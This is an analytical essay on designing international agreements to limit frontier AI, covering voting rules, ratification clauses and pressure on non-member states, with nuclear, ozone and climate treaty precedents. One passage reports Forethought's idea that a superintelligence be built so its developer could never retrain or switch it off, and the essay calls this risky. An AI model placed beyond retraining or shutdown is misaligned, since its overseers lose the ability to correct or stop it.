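Negotiators have since designed a rule that lets a veto restore sanctions instead of blocking them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return thirty days after a participant complained of a serious breach unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed that this was legal. An AI treaty could similarly suspend a violator's chip deliveries until the other parties voted to resume them. The United States and China would accept such a rule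 for themselves only if each feared the other's cheating more than it valued its own freedom to cheat.

### What each voting rule costs

Consensus makes it easier to bring in powerful states, because they know nobody can outvote them. But it also lets the least willing state set the terms and hold up matters as minor as the speaking order. According to Løvold, Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the weapons convention began as an aspiration and gradually became a requirement. One remedy is to ignore a single objector, as European governments did in 1992 when the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe suspended Yugoslavia without its consent. But the same approach would not have produced a binding mandate in Geneva, where at least two states were opposed.

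Majority voting keeps a single holdout from blocking a decision, but a state that expects to be outvoted may never join. It works better once states depend on a treaty and would lose a lot by leaving. In 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let its inspectors name those responsible for chemical attacks. Russia opposed the change but did not leave. For a limit on AI, giving every state one vote would let countries without frontier developers set the rules for the few that have them, which neither the United States nor China would accept.

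A small council can act faster and keep sensitive information among fewer governments. The MIRI draft proposes the smallest, starting with two members who each hold a veto. A council can also be larger and have no vetoes, like the IAEA's 35-member board. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, although Russia and China voted against. The IAEA's statute reserves some seats for the members most advanced in atomic technology. An AI body could similarly reserve seats for AI builders and chip suppliers, and elect the rest by region. States without a seat would have to accept decisions made by others, so they would probably want a say in electing members and a right to see inspection results.

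Votes can also reflect how much each state has at stake. In the International Monetary Fund, the United States holds about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. Suppose an AI body gave votes in proportion to Epoch AI's estimates of where AI chips have gone, with 72% for the United States, about 10% for China and 18% for everyone else. The United States would win every simple majority vote by itself, and China could block a decision only if the required majority were above 90%. Worse, a state could gain votes by building more data centres, which the agreement would be meant to control. Fixed shares would avoid that incentive but would soon become outdated.

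The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer offers a better model. Its parties can tighten limits on chemicals already covered by the treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind everyone, including those that voted no. At first the majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. Since the 1990s it has had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. Revising a limit on training compute, which would need to happen often, could similarly require majorities of both the builders and the remaining parties. The United States and China would each still have a veto if they were the only builders, but either could be outvoted if there were five.

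An agreement can use different voting rules for different decisions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand an inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, so the accused state and a few allies cannot block it. No party has ever used this right, so nobody knows whether a great power would admit the inspectors. Still, it seems sensible to let routine inspections proceed automatically, let a majority of a small council decide whether a state has broken the rules, and keep consensus for changes to the treaty's basic duties. The United States and China are most likely to accept majority rule on questions of fact, where a vote exposes a violation without committing anyone to a response.

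### Leaving a blocked forum

When a few states block a text in a forum that requires consensus, its supporters can take it to one that votes. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting a treaty on the arms trade. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. This route suits a text that a few states have blocked but most of the important states could accept.

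Governments that wanted to ban landmines had to negotiate outside the existing forum. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus to restrict mines but not ban them. That October, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, did not get it, and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban.

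The landmine ban gained more than 160 parties, which have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. A treaty on cluster munitions followed in 2008, also without the main military powers. Each country that gave up either weapon reduced the number of people at risk, whatever the others did. But parties may reconsider when a neighbour outside the treaty threatens them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty because of Russia.

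Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, wants Norway and other countries to prepare a similar process for autonomous weapons, according to Løvold. Such a process could produce clear rules much sooner than the Geneva talks, and perhaps make the weapons harder to sell or defend in public. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* adds that the states behind the treaties on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons refused to regulate only some types of these weapons. A treaty written by willing states could cover all autonomous weapons, including those not designed to kill. But it would have little direct effect on Russian or American forces, and several states that resisted binding rules in Geneva are important arms producers.

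A limit on frontier AI would be much weaker without the main powers. If a hundred countries banned training above 10^26 FLOP and the United States and China did not, hardly any planned training run would change. The exception is a treaty among the chip suppliers. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together deny new advanced chips to any data centre that refused inspection, even an American one. But all four rely on the United States for military support, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could press them hard to stop. The four could more easily agree to keep shared records of who buys advanced chips and equipment, which inspectors could use if the United States and China later agreed to a limit.

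## Deciding who must ratify first and who can join later

Negotiators write their view of which states are necessary into a treaty's entry-into-force clause. Any state named in that clause can stop the treaty from binding anyone by not ratifying it. The treaty can take effect without the other states, but its limits don't bind those that haven't ratified it.

According to a United Nations handbook on treaty drafting, negotiators sometimes require particular states to ratify a treaty before it enters into force. They want the states with the largest interests, the main funders or those crucial to carrying out the treaty to be in from the start. The handbook adds that this normally delays entry into force. Most treaties require only a certain number of ratifications, from two for a 1956 convention on slavery to sixty for the International Criminal Court.

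The wait has varied enormously:

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Opened for signature | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | August 1963 | 2 months later |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 parties with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals | September 1987 | 15 months later |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | July 1968 | 20 months later |
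| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including developed countries with 55% of that group's emissions | March 1998 | Almost 7 years later |
| Comprehensive test ban | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not yet |

A limit on AI training would weaken between signing and entry into force. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a training run of 10^24 FLOP 20 months after signing would match the capability of a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at signing. After a wait as long as the Kyoto Protocol's, it would match a run about 2,000 times larger.

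### Forty-four vetoes on the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. By the end of August 2026, 179 states had ratified it, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but nine of the 44 that matter for entry into force had not:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
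| Ratified, then revoked its ratification | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation records that the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, when the United States had still not ratified. According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira's briefing *Nuclear Testing* (2026), Russian officials present the withdrawal as a response to that delay. The withdrawal had little legal effect on Russia because the treaty had never bound it.

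The 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it takes effect are those that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated it, and had nuclear power or research reactors. The list therefore includes Bangladesh, Colombia and Peru, which were not close to testing a nuclear weapon. The real targets were the five recognised nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the negotiations, describes the objections when Britain suggested a formula in March 1996 that covered only those eight. Egypt, Japan and South Africa feared that it would legitimise the nuclear status of India, Israel and Pakistan, and India and China called it discriminatory. Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, could accept being on a list of more than forty states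 but not on a list of eight. The longer list embarrassed fewer governments, but it also let 36 more states block the treaty from taking effect.

According to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, India had said that it would not block others from adopting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Negotiators then wrote a clause that required India's ratification before the treaty could take effect. An early draft required ratification by the 37 states that would host key monitoring stations, and India responded by withdrawing its stations from the planned network. India also objected to the final draft, partly because it considered the clause contrary to customary international law, according to the UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty*. Australia had to take the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

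China, Russia and Britain had insisted on a strict clause, and the chair of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, believed that Russia would reject anything looser. He may have been wrong, according to a former American official's recollection reported by Johnson. The official recalled that Russia had privately suggested that, if the Geneva talks failed, the five nuclear powers could sign a treaty among themselves and open it to others later. Few of the negotiators in Geneva knew of this. The evidence is one person's memory, but it suggests that a successful Russian bluff could be part of the reason for 30 years of delay.

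The ratifying states cannot easily change the clause. The treaty's text, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), allows amendments only after entry into force. Until then, the states that have ratified can meet to discuss how to bring the treaty into force sooner, and they must decide by consensus. They have held such conferences since 1999.

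This causes practical problems. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test at Lop Nor in June 2020. The treaty's monitoring network, which already operates, had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for it to identify their cause. An on-site inspection might have helped, but Mukhatzhanova and Alvira point out that inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

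Still, states have conducted fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, after about 2,000 in the previous five. This near-total restraint has coincided with voluntary moratoria and a test-ban treaty that has not entered into force. An AI treaty that had not entered into force would probably achieve less, because a training run, unlike a nuclear test, produces no seismic waves for other countries to detect.

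Shortening the list of required states, as the British formula did, would not have brought the treaty into force, because six of the eight states it was really aimed at are among the nine whose ratifications are missing. Requiring only a set number of ratifications would have worked, since 148 states had ratified by the end of 2008. Inspectors could then have gone to Britain and France, and to Russia while it remained a party, but still not to China's test site at Lop Nor. An entry-into-force clause cannot make an unwilling great power join a treaty. It only determines whether the other states must wait for that power.

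### Three named states, or a share of the total

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect without France or China, although both already had nuclear weapons. The drafters defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had tested a bomb before 1967, so both countries could join later with that status, as they did in 1992. West Germany and Japan, which could have built bombs but had promised not to, waited until 1975 and 1976 to ratify because their governments first wanted to settle how inspections would work.

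The drafters also limited the treaty to 25 years at first, which made joining less risky. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. Starting early did not bring in everyone. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier draft treaty published alongside a book on AI risk, says that a single such failure could defeat a ban on superintelligence.

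The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if it was ratified by developed countries that together accounted for at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had about 36% of those emissions and Russia about 17%, and no country had enough to block the treaty alone. But after George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining countries had about 64%, and only about 47% without Russia, so the treaty could not take effect unless Russia ratified it. Russia did so in November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Both sides denied a direct exchange, though Vladimir Putin had said that the EU's cooperation would help ratification.

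Under a percentage threshold, several states share the power to block a treaty until a large one leaves, and that power then falls mainly to the next largest. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds threshold did not cause this problem because the largest consumers of the chemicals it controlled, including the United States, wanted the treaty.

Basing the ratification requirement on percentages of AI compute would work as badly as basing a voting rule on them, because the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold alone and China's share would hardly matter. It would be simpler to name both countries as required ratifiers.

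### A trigger based on GDP and population

Conjecture, an AI company in London, has proposed a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of the world's population. Conjecture chose this threshold so that members would not provoke a superpower, or bear the cost of imposing trade penalties on it, before there were enough of them to matter.

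The European Union, Britain and India would meet both conditions, on International Monetary Fund and UN estimates for 2025:

| | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5.5% |
| Britain | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| India | 3.5% | 17.8% |
| Total | about 25% | about 24% |

Adjusting GDP for price differences would raise India's share and lower the EU's, but the total would stay close to 25%. The EU and India could manage without Britain. India would be much harder to replace, since the EU and Britain together have only about 6% of the world's people. They would need Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh to make up the difference.

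This group includes one supply chokepoint, the Netherlands. It does not include Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, so TSMC could keep selling processors to customers outside the treaty.

The trigger also does not require the Netherlands to ratify. India, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Brazil, Spain, Mexico, Australia and Indonesia have about 22% of world GDP and 29% of world population, so they would satisfy it without any state that makes advanced AI chips, the memory they use or ASML's machines. In practice, France could hardly impose the treaty's trade restrictions while the Netherlands stayed out, because the EU sets trade policy for all its members.

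Treaties normally specify that the EU's ratification is not counted on top of its members' ratifications. An AI treaty would also have to state whether the EU could ratify for all 27 members at once or whether each country's parliament must approve. The EU and Canada signed a trade agreement in 2016, and about ten member states had still not ratified it nine years later.

GDP and population reasonably measure how much economic pressure a coalition can apply and how many people it represents, but not whether its members could build or prevent dangerous AI. Conjecture's trigger would therefore suit a coalition meant to push the United States and China into a halt, but it could not ensure that the states needed for the halt had joined.

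### A clause based on chips

For a limit on frontier training, the clause could refer to compute and chokepoints directly. It might provide that the treaty enters into force 30 days after ratification by:

1. the United States and China;
2. enough other states for the parties to host 90% of the world's AI compute;
3. the states or "chip-producing economies" with two-thirds of world output of each of the following: the most advanced processors, the machines that print them, and high-bandwidth memory.

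Epoch AI estimates that 82% of chips have gone to the United States and China, so the second condition would also require the hosts of nearly half the remaining chips. The third would in effect require the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. It uses the word "economies" so that it covers Taiwan.

The clause could fail in several ways. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would each have a veto and could hold out for more concessions. China could ratify and then dispute whether Taiwan's promise counted, taking credit for joining while the treaty stayed out of force. Disputes about numbers would also be hard to settle because of smuggling and poor sales records.

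The 90% condition has a more technical weakness. Suppose states hosting 92% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents had ratified. If a state that had not ratified then added half a million and nobody else added any, the share would drop to just over 89% and the treaty could not enter into force. Half a million H100s need about 700 megawatts, so one large data centre could be enough. The Kyoto and Montreal Protocols avoided this problem by using emissions and consumption, respectively, from a fixed past year. A fixed year would also work for AI, but only briefly, because it would miss new hosts and new chip factories.

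The clause also does not count trained models. If a developer published the weights of a dangerous model before the treaty entered into force, the treaty could be too late even if every required state ratified it.

### A way round a missing state

Negotiators of the comprehensive test ban considered and rejected several ways to keep holdout states from blocking the treaty. One came from the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. That treaty was to take effect once every state in the region had ratified it, but each ratifying state could waive this condition for itself. It took effect in 1969 among the states that had waived the condition, and in 2002 Cuba became the last state in the region to ratify. Australia suggested the same waiver for the test ban. Johnson writes that other delegations thought this impractical because the test ban depended on a shared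 monitoring system, which states could not set up or fund through individual waivers.

Austria proposed a collective version in which, if the treaty had not entered into force after two years, the states that had ratified could meet and decide to apply all or part of it provisionally. The United States objected that provisional application would lack full legal force and so could not properly support an inspection of a suspected violator. This objection is sound for inspections of unwilling states, but it is weaker for a training limit that the United States and China both want to start, since each could agree to admit the other's inspectors.

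An AI treaty could adopt Austria's idea with a shorter deadline. If the United States and China had ratified but the other conditions were still unmet after six months, the ratifying states could vote to bring the treaty into force among themselves, provided those two agreed. Suppliers could then no longer block the treaty by delaying, so they would have much less reason to delay. But the United States and China might stop trying to persuade suppliers to ratify once the treaty could start without them.

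Provisional application would let the two governments apply the limit from the day they signed, which could also discourage a rush before the deadline. France and China both carried out nuclear tests in 1995 and 1996, while the test ban was being negotiated, and stopped only when they had the data they wanted. An AI developer that expected a limit next year would have the same reason to start its largest run now. Because either government could end provisional application at any time by giving notice, it should be a stopgap lasting only months.

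### When a small start held

The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 is the best precedent for beginning with very few states. After years of failed talks on a complete ban, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and agreed in less than two weeks to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not ban underground tests, which removed the dispute over inspections. About a hundred other states signed within months.

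France and China refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964, did so until 1980. Together they carried out about sixty atmospheric tests after the treaty began, but none of the three original parties left in response.

They had little reason to. The United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads in 1963, while France had barely begun to build an arsenal and China had none. The original parties could also go on developing weapons underground, and did. Johnson credits both this treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty with gradually drawing in states that had not joined at first. France and China never signed the partial ban, but both had stopped atmospheric testing long before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

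In 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had earlier insisted on counting British and French missiles, and Gorbachev helped make the agreement possible by dropping that demand.

China never joined the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, so it was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific, Harry Harris, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. Russia also complained about its neighbours' missiles, and in 2007 it joined the United States in inviting other states to adopt the ban, but none did. When the United States left in 2019, it formally cited a Russian missile that it considered a violation,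 but Donald Trump had also named China as a reason. The Russian missile might have ended the treaty even without a Chinese build-up, but China's missiles made Washington less interested in saving it.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its expiry in February 2026 left the two largest nuclear arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, so third countries were again only part of the reason the limits ended.

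Other nuclear states are a large part of the difficulty in replacing New START. American officials want China included because its arsenal has grown from about 240 warheads in 2010 to more than 600. Russia wants to include Britain and France, which together have about 400 deployed warheads. Under another equal limit of 1,550, Moscow could count roughly 1,950 American, British and French warheads against it, and Washington could count more than 2,100 Russian and Chinese ones, so each could argue that equal limits put it at a disadvantage. China sees no reason to accept limits before the United States and Russia make deep cuts.

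Trump proposed a three-way cap to Xi Jinping in May 2026 and said he had received "a very positive response", though China had previously been unenthusiastic about such a pact, as the Associated Press notes.

In 2010, China had less than a sixth as many warheads as the treaty allowed each side, and by 2026 it had about two-fifths as many. A limit between two rivals seems to hold while outsiders are too weak to upset the balance. It also helps if the parties keep other ways to protect themselves, as they did in 1963, and if outsiders can join later when they change their minds.

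### Whether AI leaves enough time

China tested its first bomb in 1964, and American leaders did not start pressing seriously for Chinese limits until more than fifty years later. Countries will not have that much time with AI. By the estimates for a halt without new chips, France would reach the old frontier in about two years. By comparison, West Germany took more than five years to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty after signing it in 1969, even though it was an American ally.

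Progress by a state outside the agreement could end the agreement before that state built anything dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a pact between NATO members and China. Finke thinks the most representative case of withdrawal is one where a lagging non-member obtains enough chips for a training run at the pact's limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that parties be able to leave on four months' notice, in time to stay ahead.

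Scher and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. Their draft requires a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters in that time. Finke's rule would make cautious governments more willing to join, but it would also let an outsider with one new building set off a race among the parties. The stricter rule protects the halt better if states obey it. But a great power that had decided to leave probably would not surrender its chips first, so the rule would mainly bind states the coalition could already coerce.

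Under international law, a state can leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke suggests that the rise of a state outside the treaty could count as one. But this rule covers only changes the parties did not foresee. If negotiators had discussed how soon France could catch up, the parties would find it hard to argue that they had not foreseen it.

Starting with only a few states is safest for agreements that do not depend on how far behind outsiders are. For example, the United States and China lose nothing by exchanging incident warnings while France stays out. Scher and colleagues propose beginning with transparency and confidence-building before any halt. This follows the 1963 example of starting with few states and modest duties.

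The United States and China could start a limit on training alone only if they controlled the supply of new chips almost at once. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would therefore have to cooperate within months, while France and other countries that might build advanced AI could join within a year or so. The original agreement should set the terms for late members, including what they must declare, which inspections they must accept and what vote they would get. France could then join on existing terms, as it did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, without reopening the bargain between the United States and China.

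## Dealing with states that stay outside

Some governments will refuse to join an agreement whatever its terms. This matters little when the aim is to exchange incident reports, but a limit on frontier AI could fail if a single non-party builds the systems that members have agreed not to build. Outsiders can also do damage with much less hardware than those systems would require, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team lists several ways in a defence of its draft treaty.

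One option for a state outside the coalition is to hire AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 of them. They also cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for general-purpose AI, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a frontier model. A country that hired a few dozen researchers who lost their jobs because of a halt could improve its training methods and so need fewer chips. The MIRI group thinks a state with little hardware would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage this way. But progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold.

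Companies could move to a state outside the agreement, or stay where they are and rent chips in one. A party could also use an outside state's data centres for training that inspectors would notice at home, and the possibility alone would make the parties trust each other less. Companies outside the agreement would avoid the cost of inspections and could sell newer models. Their competitors inside would lose customers and might press their own governments to leave.

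The parties also have to watch every country that stays out. This is hardest at the start, when few parties share the work and there are many outsiders to watch, so small countries may put off joining. And if the parties discovered an outsider was close to superintelligence and doubted they could stop it, those with enough chips might leave the agreement and race to build it themselves.

### Whether partial membership can be enough

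The MIRI group admits that a halt without every country cannot remove the risk completely. But it argues that if a coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and the cloud companies that rent them out, it could still make a forbidden project slow, easy to detect and likely to fail. Outsiders could not buy new chips, and their old ones would wear out. They also could not secretly train a banned model on rented chips in a member's data centre, because inspectors would be monitoring the site.

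This works well against a country that starts with almost no chips, but badly against France, which might reach the old frontier in about two years on the chips it already has, before many of them wore out. The MIRI group accepts that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips have to join. At least 21 states have enough chips on their territory to exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP within a month. A partial coalition would therefore have to include most of these states, or at least control the chips they host.

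The main inducement in the MIRI group's draft is that parties could keep buying and running AI chips under supervision, without fear that other states would act against them. New members would also get time on the coalition's computers for socially useful work, and poorer countries would get technical help. The founders would pay for most of the early monitoring, so later members would join a system that already worked. Former AI developers would get funded jobs in safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire. Evidence from environmental treaties suggests that such help attracts members, but governments that want superintelligence for themselves probably care little about it.

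Parties would first put pressure on outsiders through trade. Under the draft, they would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips inside the coalition, but Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties could cut off this access too, along with access to AI models. The MIRI group would also have parties ban imports of AI services from non-parties and limit the supply of raw materials to their chip industries. Parties would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest.

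If a state seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, the draft would allow parties to take "protective actions", including hacking the project, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. A party would need credible evidence and, except in emergencies, would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or change a government, and it would have to publish its reasons for acting and the conditions under which it would stop.

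Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies when a state has suffered an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. Non-parties, unlike states that joined the draft, would not have accepted in advance that others might act against them. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia would also hardly be credible.

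### When the superpowers are the outsiders

The MIRI plan assumes that the United States and China lead the coalition, while Conjecture wants middle powers to press the two into joining. It argues that middle powers can't win a race to superintelligence, so their only other choice is what it calls the "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with one superpower and hoping it respects their independence after it wins.

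Once the coalition reached its GDP and population thresholds, its members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The treaty would also list forbidden kinds of AI research and set a penalty for each in advance. As a country's work became more dangerous, the members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence.

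All members would impose each penalty together. The target would know what to expect, and it would have to spread any retaliation across the whole group. Conjecture hopes that as the coalition grows, it will eventually benefit from the superpowers' rivalry. Either superpower could badly hurt the other by joining first and leaving it to face the rest of the world alone.

The coalition would start from a weak position. The European Union, Britain and India produce about a quarter of world GDP, roughly as much as the United States alone, and China produces about another sixth. Cutting off both superpowers at once would be extremely expensive for the members. Critics point out that leaders in Washington or Beijing who expected superintelligence within two to five years might accept enormous losses to get it. Conjecture answers that sanctions could still slow their projects and give the middle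 powers time to prepare a military threat, but it concedes that economic pressure alone may fail if the coalition forms late.

Another objection is that Washington could break up the group by dealing with its members one at a time. Members can easily promise to share the cost of retaliation, but the United States can offer one country a trade deal and threaten to withdraw military protection from another. Something similar happened in 2025, when Donald Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country. Britain made its own deal in May, and Japan and the European Union made theirs in July. China retaliated with tariffs and limits on rare-earth exports, and obtained a truce.

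Conjecture's researchers replied that this was a good point and that the first version of their plan had not addressed it. They suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. They also argued that a coalition would need leaders who were truly convinced of the danger. A government that expected an American superintelligence to end its independence, even if everything else went well, would be hard to persuade to leave with offers of money or other benefits.

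The second part of the reply is more convincing. Heavy penalties for leaving would discourage countries from joining, and a member under American pressure might face worse from the United States if it stayed. The coalition might do better to promise help to any member under pressure. A 2023 EU law allows the bloc to retaliate jointly when an outside power tries to coerce a member, but the EU did not use this law against the 2025 tariffs.

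### Bargaining with chips

China's limits on rare-earth exports worked because American companies could not quickly find another supplier. The states that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment have similar leverage. Forethought recommends that they trade these supplies for access to frontier AI. They would ask for the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. They could strengthen their position by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies and building a relationship with China as an alternative.

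Such a deal is weak because the United States could break it later. Chips already delivered would keep working, and a country with superintelligence might no longer need its suppliers. Forethought therefore suggests "kill switches", which would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew their access. It expects this to become realistic only once governments understand how much power superintelligence could bring. Even then, Washington would have to accept that foreign governments could destroy its most valuable industry.

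Forethought proposes that the suppliers demand a pause if they are still falling behind, though it thinks the United States might refuse if the risk of losing control seemed low. The suppliers could then demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse to help dominate other countries. This would be binding only if the United States could never retrain the system or switch it off. Forethought admits that such a restriction might seem insane to Americans. It would also be a terrible idea if the system turned out to have some other fault.

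Forethought's plan could help or hinder a halt. Suppliers that get frontier models in return for chips gain from continued development, and selling to China would speed up development there. But suppliers could also use their leverage to secure inspections or a pause, which Forethought counts among the possible benefits of stronger middle powers. The drawbacks it lists include a higher risk of war and more competitors racing to build dangerous technology. Negotiators who want a halt should therefore offer the suppliers guaranteed access to the best permitted models before the suppliers make a deal that depends on new ones. The suppliers also have a reason to hurry, since Forethought expects their leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

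### How earlier treaties treated outsiders

*Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) explains that environmental treaties often limit trade with non-parties unless those states meet the treaty's requirements, and often require parties to encourage others to join.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the most successful example. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), gives the original rules. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, and from 1993 developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Parties also had to list products containing the chemicals and then ban imports of those products from non-parties. Later amendments, included in UNEP's current text, extended the import ban to more chemicals.

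A country could avoid the restrictions without joining if it submitted data and the parties agreed that it was meeting the limits. According to Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about whether the trade rules were mainly meant to get as many countries as possible to join or to stop factories from moving to countries without limits. An AI agreement would need to do both. A similar exemption could help Taiwan, which could follow the rules and keep trading even if China prevented it from becoming a party.

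By 2009 every UN member had joined the protocol. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators that used the chemicals, joined in 1992. But China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay for developing countries' switch to substitutes, so trade pressure was not the only cause. Substitutes also made the chemicals fairly cheap to give up, whereas a country that gave up superintelligence would have no substitute for the military advantage it hoped to gain.

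The Montreal parties also considered banning products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, since inspectors could not tell from the product how a factory had made it. An import ban on AI services would face the same problem, because a customer cannot tell from a chatbot's answers how much compute was used to train it. Parties to an AI agreement would probably have to ban all AI services from a non-party or require its companies to accept inspections.

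The MIRI group's examples are North Korea and Iran. Both belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when their suspicious nuclear work came to light, so they are mainly examples of states that cheat or leave. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw, then suspended the notice with one day left. The next year it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and the freeze lasted eight years. When North Korea left in 2003, it claimed that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice. Many states don't recognise the withdrawal, as Finke notes, but this has not stopped the weapons programme. UN sanctions began after the first bomb test in 2006 and later covered most of the country's exports. North Korea had about 50 warheads by January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

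Iran's opponents did more to stop it from building a bomb and got better results. A computer virus destroyed about a thousand of its uranium centrifuges around 2010, assassins killed several of its nuclear scientists, and the 2015 agreement limited its enrichment until after the United States withdrew in 2018. Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran denied wanting a bomb and had not built one by then, 23 years after the world learned of its secret enrichment plant. But after the bombing, inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

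The states that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty faced milder consequences. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998 but lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their ban on trade with countries that refuse full inspections. A coalition against superintelligence could likewise be tempted to forgive an outsider that was useful for something else.

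Delaying Iran's nuclear programme was valuable because an Iranian bomb would have mainly endangered its region. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also survived North Korea's bomb, whereas a halt to AI development might not survive one superintelligence. Opponents of an AI project would probably have less time as well. Iran's opponents had years to study its enrichment plants, but a developer with enough chips can finish a data centre in months.

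### How far denial has kept chips from China

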